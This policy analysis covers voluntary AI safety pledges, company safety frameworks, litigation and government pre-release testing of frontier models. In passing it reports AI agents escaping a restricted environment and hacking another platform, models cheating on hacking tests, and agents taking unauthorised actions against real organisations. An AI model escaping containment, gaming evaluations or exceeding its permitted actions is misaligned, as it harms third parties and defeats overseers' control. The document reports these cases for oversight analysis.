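A zero can mean that a company did not do what it promised, or that it did but published nothing about it. Anthropic, for instance, lost the mark for limiting access to weights because its safety framework described tools for managing access without specifying that they applied to weights. Amazon got no mark for detecting insider threats because the researchers found no evidence specific to its Nova models, although a cloud computing company very likely has a programme for this.

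If companies had published only half of the security measures they had taken, a score of 17 percent would mean they had taken about a third of what they promised. If they had published a fifth, they would have taken most of it. Nobody outside the companies knows the true fraction, and companies have good reasons to keep some security details private. But at least one company disclosed something under each of the three security questions, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping thieves.

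High scores may overstate what a company has done, because a published claim may be untrue or incomplete. The researchers were also sometimes generous. They gave Meta the mark for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. On other questions they were stricter than the companies. Salesforce counted its bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for finding flaws, towards the pledge on reporting weaknesses, but the researchers gave it no credit because Salesforce had not specified that the scheme covered its AI systems.

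A year after the pledges, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review questioned the first seven signatories, and all but Inflection answered. She found more progress on red-teaming and watermarks than on sharing information and on public and third-party reporting. Wang and colleagues report that her findings broadly agreed with theirs.

All the scores describe the end of 2024, and companies can quickly change what they publish. The researchers praised Anthropic for a web page that matched each of its commitments to its actions. By early March 2025, Anthropic had deleted several of the 2023 pledges from that part of its site, apparently without notice, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, spotted the change. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias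 And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark then said the company still intended to honour its commitments. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page, last updated in July 2026, now groups its work under themes shared by several sets of promises. Clark's statement suggests that Anthropic had not withdrawn from the pledges, but they did not require a company to disclose a withdrawal.

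### Evidence from the chemical industry

Nobody can measure what the White House pledges changed, so the best available evidence comes from industries where outsiders could measure results. American chemical companies created the Responsible Care programme in 1989, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent during the 1980s. The Chemical Manufacturers Association required all its members, about 180 companies by the late 1990s, to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

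King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), describe how little the codes demanded in practice. The pollution code called for continuing reductions in waste but did not specify how much, so a company could have complied by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year in a report signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to verify. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

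Scholars disagreed about whether such a programme could work. Some expected informal pressure to be enough, because executives would be embarrassed to lag behind their peers, companies would adopt new values, and useful techniques would spread at the association's meetings. Others expected polluters to join for the good name and then do little. Membership could even help these companies hide, because customers and neighbours find it harder to pick out the bad ones when every company displays the same badge.

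King and Lenox tested these predictions by comparing the toxic releases that members and non-members reported to the federal government. They found that members had improved more slowly than non-members since the programme began. They concluded that an industry will struggle to regulate itself effectively without explicit sanctions.

This does not prove that Responsible Care made companies pollute more, because companies chose whether to join the association, and members may have differed from non-members in ways the data did not capture. Toxic releases also cover only part of what the codes addressed, which included worker safety and transport. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that peer pressure alone was working well. Responsible Care also required more of companies than the White House did, since its members had to file an annual report.

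Lenox told a student newspaper, the Duke Chronicle, that the chemical industry as a whole was getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). In the same article, the industry replied that it had since replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that successful programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and often use third parties to check compliance. The nuclear industry's own safety association had gone further, since King and Lenox report that it twice showed the NRC its private assessments of plants, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

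In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) examined which companies follow through on commitments to police themselves. They studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Plants were more likely to keep their commitments if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were also more likely to do so if they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement that deters violations.

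Their study is also observational, and a regulator that already inspects a plant for air pollution is far better equipped than anyone monitoring an AI developer. Still, the White House did not threaten companies with a specific punishment when they signed, and on this evidence that was no disadvantage. The greater weakness was that nobody monitored the companies afterwards. The finding about poor compliers also suggests that voluntary pledges work least well on the companies that most need to change.

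AI has no equivalent of the toxic release data. Chemical plants had to report their emissions whether or not they joined Responsible Care, so King and Lenox could compare members with non-members. A similar study of the White House pledges would need comparable records of security breaches, test results and harmful incidents from both signatories and non-signatories.

### When a public promise has legal force

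A company that makes a voluntary commitment does not thereby escape the general law on lying to customers. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. Under a policy that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted in 1983, the agency has to show three things:

- The company made a claim, or left something out, in a way likely to mislead.
- Consumers acting reasonably would have understood it in the misleading sense.
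- The claim was material, meaning likely to affect what people bought or did.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Private citizens cannot sue under the FTC Act, but every state has a similar law, and most of these allow some private suits.

If a signatory of the 2023 pledges never set up an insider threat programme, an FTC lawyer would first have to find out, probably by demanding internal documents. Even then, a broken promise is not automatically a false statement. If the company meant to keep its word in 2023 and changed its mind in 2024, its pledge was true when it made it. Materiality would be even harder to prove, because few people choose a chatbot based on whether its maker has an insider threat programme. The case would be much stronger if the company had told business customers on a sales page that the programme already existed. Where a pledge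 says only that companies "commit generally" to something, no lawyer could prove that a company had broken it.

When the FTC does win, it can turn a promise into something close to a binding rule. The agency accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, and a 2012 settlement put the company under a formal order. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty to resolve charges that it had violated that order. The penalty was not for the broken promises alleged in the original case.

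Campaigners and state officials have tried to use consumer law against AI developers. In March 2023 an advocacy group asked the FTC to stop OpenAI from issuing new commercial releases of GPT-4, calling it "biased, deceptive, and a risk to privacy and public safety", according to Reuters' *US advocacy group asks FTC to stop new OpenAI GPT releases* (2023). In June 2026 the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI under the state's deceptive and unfair practices law, alleging that it had misrepresented the safety of ChatGPT. That September Florida also asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. After that request, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Eight more states sued in October. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*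 reported in November that the judge had not yet ruled on Florida's request.

Investors can also sue under securities law. A shareholder suing for fraud generally has to prove that the company knowingly or recklessly made a materially false or misleading statement, and that the shareholder relied on it and lost money as a result. If a material misstatement appears in the registration statement that a company files before selling shares to the public, buyers can recover their losses even if the company made it in good faith.

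Anthropic filed such a document in October 2026. It devotes 93 of 335 pages to risks, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* reported. One is that its models may develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Warnings like this mainly protect the company, because investors who were told of a danger can hardly complain that the company hid it. The protection is weaker if the company describes something that has already happened as merely possible. For example, if Anthropic had skipped a promised safety test before filing, a warning that it might someday skip one could be misleading.

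The deeper limitation is that securities law protects people who buy shares, so someone harmed by a model has no claim under it. A shareholder has no claim either if the company breaks a safety promise and the share price does not fall. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing covers dangers to investors at length but contains little about dangers to everyone else.

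### The November 2026 lawsuit

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofit groups, including Irreplaceable Education Fund and Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with an incident from that July, when hundreds of AI agents escaped a restricted environment at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform. OpenAI did not find out for days. The complaint then quotes the companies' own leaders on the dangers of AI, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who estimated a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly".

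The groups want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best one they had on the day of the complaint. They also want it to bar AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

California's Unfair Competition Law covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. The suit depends mainly on the danger the companies create, so the plaintiffs do not need to show that anyone broke a pledge or misled a customer. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) lists three state policies that the companies allegedly violated: promoting the safe development of frontier AI, preventing businesses from creating a public nuisance, and protecting computer systems from unauthorised access.

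The plaintiffs must first show that they have standing to sue. Since 2004, this law has required private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reported that the groups say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. That argument has a fair chance, because California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can qualify by spending staff time to counter a threat to its mission, provided it did not do so merely to prepare a lawsuit.

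They would then have to prove the unfair or unlawful conduct separately against each company. For a public nuisance, they would need to show that the company caused a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. The hacking incidents help prove this, and California law does not let a developer defend itself by arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. The executives' warnings are weaker evidence. They help show that the companies knew of the danger, but a 2015 remark by Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, about the end of the world proves little about a model OpenAI trained in 2026.

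The plaintiffs' hardest task is probably justifying the remedy. A judge who finds that agents broke into computers unlawfully could order better containment without freezing development across five companies. California courts can also decline cases under this law that would require them to decide complex economic policy, and the defendants will surely argue that this is such a case. If the judge granted the freeze, someone would have to define "more capable" for systems that improve at some tasks and not others, and check what the companies were training in private. The court has no inspectors, so it would have to rely on the companies' reports or appoint an outside expert.

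The suit may also affect what companies are willing to disclose. The complaint quotes a filing made to the securities regulator two days earlier, in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Securities law gives Anthropic a strong reason to keep publishing such warnings to investors. Companies have no comparable reason to keep making the voluntary disclosures that Wang and colleagues scored, and a cautious lawyer might now advise them to publish fewer.

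## The Seoul commitments and rules that companies write for themselves

The White House pledges of 2023 did not specify any test result that should stop a release. In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments, which were hosting a summit in Seoul, also set no limit themselves, but they persuaded 16 companies to promise that each would set its own limits and stop if it could not stay within them.

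### What the companies promised

The Seoul commitments drew signatories from more countries than the White House pledges did. Besides large American developers, they included Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Zhipu from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

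Each company agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. The company would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless reduced, explain how it had chosen them, monitor how close its models were to them, and describe what it would do when a model reached one. If nothing could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all. The full text is in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

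That last promise went well beyond the White House text, but each company alone decided whether it applied. Companies would take advice on thresholds from "trusted actors", including their own governments "as appropriate". They would explain how outsiders took part in assessing risks, "if at all". They could also withhold details from the public if disclosure would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information.

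The signatories also agreed that their approaches might "evolve", provided that they published the changes and their reasons. This clause covers all eight numbered paragraphs of the commitments, including the one that contains the promise to stop. Read literally, the clause lets a company drop even that promise if it publishes its reasons.

### From a dangerous ability to a decision

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, covers dangerous abilities such as helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon. It sets two thresholds for this ability. A model has "High" capability if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It has "Critical" capability if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process without people.

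Staff then test the model, starting with automated tests, which are cheap enough to run often. If the scores are high enough to cause concern, staff move to slower methods, such as expert red-teaming or trials that compare people working with and without the model.

If the model reaches High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. These might include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring conversations, banning abusive users and guarding the weights more closely. If the model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee can overrule them.

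Applying these rules depends much on judgement, because no test directly measures whether a novice could build a weapon, and nobody can ethically let one try. When OpenAI released its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached its High threshold in biology, but it applied the High safeguards as a precaution. The same discretion would let a company under commercial pressure decide that unclear evidence was not enough to require them.

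An earlier warning can make this judgement less abrupt. In July 2025, the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a model framework that places a "yellow line" before each "red line". According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, developers would add protections and oversight as a model approached the yellow line. Crossing the red line could lead to restrictions on its release or further development. For biology, the framework recommends specific sets of test questions, so a developer can track a model's scores from one version to the next.

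### Who published a framework

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps an undated list of these documents called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It names 12 of the 20 signatories as having published one. Ten of those were among the original 16 signatories, and the other two are Magic and Nvidia. Of the remaining eight, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, and six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

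Three of the six that published nothing are Chinese, but Chinese developers have made a separate set of promises. Seventeen, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024, and five more signed an updated version in July 2025. They agreed to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but did not publish the results.

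Outside reviewers have found the published frameworks weak. In late 2025 the French nonprofit SaferAI graded 12 of them against 65 criteria taken from risk management in older dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored only 52 percent. Hardly any company had quantified the risk it would tolerate or specified the level of AI ability at which it would pause development. A critique from the Federation of American Scientists, which METR links to, found the thresholds underspecified and the safeguards not conservative enough.

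The low scores partly reflect the state of the science. Developers lack the failure data that nuclear engineers have, so any number they published would be largely a guess. The missing pause thresholds are harder to excuse, because the Seoul text requires that it be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, and outsiders cannot do that if the company never says what would count as a breach.

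By late 2026, California had begun requiring large developers to publish a framework and follow it, so the number of frameworks mattered less and what a company could remove from its own mattered more.

### What Anthropic removed in February 2026

Anthropic published its first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, describes how the original policy worked. Anthropic defined AI Safety Levels, each consisting of a level of capability and the protections it would require. If Anthropic could not put the protections in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment.

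Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contained that commitment. Anthropic instead promised to publish a "frontier safety roadmap" of goals and to report on risks every three to six months, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026). The contents list of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also includes procedures for external review of the risk reports. A separate chapter recommends industry-wide measures, and Anthropic no longer promises to take all of them on its own.

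Anthropic's main reason was competition. It had hoped that the industry would come to agree on the risks, but it had not. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments no longer made sense. In a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost reported, the company also blamed the lack of effective regulation. A further, technical reason was that the thresholds had turned out to be "far more ambiguous" than Anthropic expected, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*.

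Critics replied that the pause commitment was what had made the policy worth having. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic had given up hard barriers to release and would now make arguments that seemed reasonable to itself and decide that the benefits exceeded the risks. Mowshowitz credited the company for being open about the change, since it could have quietly broken the commitment later or changed the policy just before a release.

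Anthropic's argument about competition is serious. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model without protections, a pause at Anthropic removes only Anthropic's share of the risk, and the company may also lose influence over the rest of the industry. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and version 2 of its policy already allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, as long as Anthropic publicly acknowledged the danger and pressed the US government to act. Anthropic could have kept the pause and used this exception when needed. Removing the pause meant it no longer had to show that a rival had actually passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

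The argument from ambiguity is better supported, and a later dispute illustrates it. In November 2026 METR published an investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, for which four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself was probably responsible for most of the change. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was commenting on colleagues' work, thought the company had already crossed it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted many of the findings but said it was hard to know the exact size of the speed-up.

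Outsiders could not settle the question, because Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence as commercially sensitive, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Ambiguity is a better reason to define a threshold more precisely, or to let somebody else decide whether a model has crossed it, than to remove the consequence of crossing it.

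Anthropic lists four versions of its rules that took effect between 24 February and 26 May 2026, the latest of them version 3.3, and marks the changes in the last three. Some owners of American nuclear plants, by contrast, left their accident guidelines unchanged for more than a decade. Frequent revision is probably better than that in a field that changes this quickly. But an auditor checking whether a company met its commitments in March has to use the version in force then, and a company that expects to miss a requirement can change it first.

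### What happens if a rival relaxes its safeguards

Other developers have also made their safeguards depend on what rivals do. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to confirm that this had happened, publicly acknowledge that it was making the change, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that some of its measures would do little good unless the whole industry took them, and that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted something similar.

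An appendix to Anthropic's current policy commits the company to at least matching its competitors' safety efforts. Time also reported a promise to delay development if Anthropic's leaders believed both that the company was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

These clauses have a reasonable purpose, but they set no fixed minimum. Suppose three developers protect their models at levels 9, 7 and 4 on a ten-point scale, and the third then drops to 2. A company that has promised only to stay above the worst can now fall to 3 without breaking its promise. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent such a large drop, but OpenAI decides whether the condition is met. Anthropic's promise to delay also weakens as the race gets closer, because a company level with its rivals does not consider itself ahead.

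### The restraint of November 2026

Nine months after dropping the pause, Anthropic announced a delay that did not depend on its rivals. On 30 November its chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that proposed legislation and described steps the company was already taking. Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January for its next model. The delay would last at least six weeks and give staff time to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as people intend. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that no particular incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

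Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. Work on safety, security and alignment is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. The company also delayed the general release of some newer models until its filters against misuse improved, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei presented the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

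This seems to conflict with Anthropic's argument in February that a developer holding back alone would only hand the lead to less careful ones. The two positions are compatible if the delay is short enough. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers usually trail one another by a few months at most and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. By that reasoning, a company acting alone can give up only part of its lead, so it cannot delay for long.

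The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the measures' effects. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives a median estimate that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thinks the group's model slightly understates the effect. The estimate is small largely because Anthropic delayed one training run but did not stop its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods, so the model they start training in January should benefit from what they learn in December.

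The 14-day wait would matter more if developers kept to it the whole time AI is taking over AI research, because it would apply again to each new model. Gould and Bostock (2026) made a separate calculation for superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. The first two columns of results below are Lifland's medians, and the last is from Gould and Bostock.

| Length of wait | AI matches the best human AI researchers | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
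|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later (for a 60-day wait) |

Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is limited because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Their result does not independently confirm Lifland's, since they used the AI Futures Project's own model, which is built to describe a rapid takeover of research by AI. Many people doubt that such a takeover will happen. The project's members are among those most worried about it, however, so they had little reason to play down a measure against it. Lifland thinks that the waiting period is worth practising but too short, and that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and an agreement with China.

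Outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic keeps to these measures. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic also decides which work counts as safety research, which is exempt from the 14-day wait. The METR staff promised "employee-like" access by Anthropic might be able to check both the dates and the exemptions, if that access includes training schedules and research logs.

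Tech Trenches also found that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in the filing for its stock market listing in October, where it told investors that it had recently put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month". This makes the delay more believable, because a false statement in such a filing can lead to lawsuits. It gives much less assurance about the future, since Anthropic could shorten the 14-day wait next year without having said anything false in November.

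In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's statement that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

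## Testing agreements with government institutes in the United States and Britain

When Amodei wrote that, government staff had been testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI for about two years. Neither CAISI nor AISI can require developers to provide a model, so their staff test the models developers choose to share, for as long as developers allow.

A test usually starts when a developer gives the institute's staff access to a nearly finished model. The staff give the model tasks they have designed, such as breaking into a mock company network, and tell the developer what they found. The developer then decides whether to change anything.

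Testers need the model in two forms. A version with its safeguards reduced or removed lets them measure what the model can do, because they can learn little about how well a model could attack a network if it refuses to try. The guarded version lets them measure how hard it is to get round the refusals. The public normally gets only the guarded version, so outsiders can't properly test the abilities of a closed model without the developer's help. They don't need that help to test open-weight models, which anyone can download. In mid-2026 AISI found that two of these, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

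Developers benefit from having their systems tested by government staff, some of whom know secrets about weapons and state hacking that a company cannot lawfully obtain. A developer may also want good relations with the government because it is a large customer. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* reported that a week before CAISI's newest agreements, the Pentagon had arranged to use seven AI companies' systems on its classified networks.

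### CAISI's agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements with CAISI in August 2024. By the end of that year, CAISI and AISI had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

CAISI renegotiated the agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. The hacking abilities of Mythos, a model Anthropic had recently unveiled, had alarmed officials.

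The main public account of the terms is NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

| Subject | What NIST announced |
|---|---|
| Timing | CAISI evaluates models before public release and can assess them again afterwards |
| Version | Developers "frequently" provide models with safeguards reduced or removed |
| Place | The agreements support testing in classified environments |
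| People | Evaluators from other agencies may take part and give feedback through a joint taskforce |
| Response to findings | Product improvements are voluntary |
| Minimum testing time, publication rights, notice of withdrawal | Not mentioned |

Developers frequently supply versions without safeguards, but they could presumably stop without breaking any rule or agreement. A company can presumably also leave an agreement when it likes. The government can reopen the terms too, as it did in the renegotiation, which followed an election and came with little public explanation.

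CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. The announcement doesn't name the models or give any results, so readers can't tell from it which models reached customers without a government test. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers would help criminals. The terms of the agreements are less sensitive, but Rozen, Acharya and Shakil, reporting on the executive order of June 2026, noted that the details of the May agreements had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website.

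One piece of CAISI's work is public because OpenAI described it in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). By OpenAI's account, CAISI staff had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and learned how the system was built. They began serious attempts to attack it only after its release. They found two previously unknown security flaws, which at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections. They then combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent and got past those protections about half the time. A skilled attacker could have taken over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites.

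OpenAI presents this as proof that voluntary cooperation improves security, and in this case it probably did. But OpenAI had already released the product to customers when CAISI found the flaws.

### AISI's access

The British government set up AISI in 2023. AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its access to these systems depends on arrangements with individual companies. It announced a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and another with Microsoft in May 2026, the same day CAISI announced its own.

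The British government, which employs AISI's testers, also has other reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI. The partnership that the technology secretary signed with the company in July 2025 covers security research, but also the use of OpenAI's models in public services and possible investment in British data centres, as Computer Weekly's *UK government signs partnership with OpenAI* reported.

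AISI publishes far more about individual American models than CAISI does. Its 2026 publications include evaluations of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, a study of models cheating in its hacking tests, and a finding that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra launched unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. AISI has also published an account of a failure in its own testing, when AI agents in a routine hacking test took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later examined why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had behaved this way, and tightened the security of its test systems. Testing a model without safeguards is itself risky, so developers should ask how the testers will contain such a model before handing it over.

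British governments have discussed legislation since at least July 2024, when the King's Speech, which sets out a government's programme, said that ministers would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. In April 2025 there was still no binding regulation, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. AISI's testing was still voluntary in September 2026. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said it was time to draw a clear line so that people keep control of AI, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, but AISI would need a statute to enforce such a line.

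### One evaluation from access to report

Burnham had already seen the results of a test that AISI published the next day. The test used a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which AISI had spent five months building with SpecterOps, an American security company. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on defending computer networks, reviewed the design. Its reviewers found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Unlike The Last Ones, an easier network AISI had built, Zero Energy had no planted way in.

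The fictional company does sensitive commercial research. Its network has three separate parts, protected by measures such as encrypted traffic and a special workstation for administrators. AISI gave the models one instruction, to gain administrator control of the part that held the research. The models had no passwords or internet connection.

AISI ran three OpenAI models with their safeguards against hacking switched off. It tested a pre-release version of the newest, GPT-6.2 Astra, from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model in mid-November.

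| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | None | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra stopped because of an unrelated technical fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's record is good evidence of reliability despite the small number of runs, because a model with a true success rate below 78 percent would have less than a one in 20 chance of succeeding in all 12. Both successful models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier networks.

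Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the test's limitations. The network had automatic protection on its machines but no security team watching for intruders. AISI had turned off one Windows security feature because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates. Real companies also tend to have bigger networks that rely on cloud services. The most serious problem was a setup mistake that let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. The result is therefore much stronger evidence of what a model can do once it has that access than of whether it could gain it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI plans to test models both with and without initial access in the next version.

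Other conditions probably made the result too low. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI described the result as a minimum because a larger budget or help from a skilled person could improve the models' performance.

Britain's NCSC acted on the findings the day they were published, telling organisations to treat any analysis of their hacking risks from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date and to fix flaws in exposed systems within hours. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, warned against reading the test as proof that AI can break into any well-defended organisation. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

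The result confirmed a decision OpenAI had already made. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) had rated the model Critical for hacking, the top level in its framework. A model can reach this level by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal. Zero Energy closely resembles that description, apart from the head start. The evidence was useful because Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, had seen no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

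In response to the December report, OpenAI said that AISI had tested a version from before the launch and that customers got the model with stricter protections. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI had also planned to limit versions that refuse fewer hacking requests to a smaller group of approved users. It is unclear whether AISI's work prompted this. Zero Energy showed how much now depends on OpenAI's safeguards, but it did not test them.

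The exercise also showed how quickly a test can become obsolete. The successful runs cost a total of roughly $7,000 at public prices, far less than the cost of five months of expert work. AISI had expected no public model to complete Zero Energy in 2026. Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) quotes the institute as warning that models may soon beat new simulations before anyone has finished building them. AISI plans to run other developers' models on this simulation.

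### Short, partial and refused access

AISI had about four days with GPT-6.2 Astra. Twelve 15-hour runs add up to more than seven days, so it must have run several at once. In that time, GPT-6 Astra could have completed only two typical runs in a row. Short access tends to produce reassuring results, because a slow model can look incapable when testers stop it early. AISI has shown that a model's apparent capability changes when a test allows more computing, and it said that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time.

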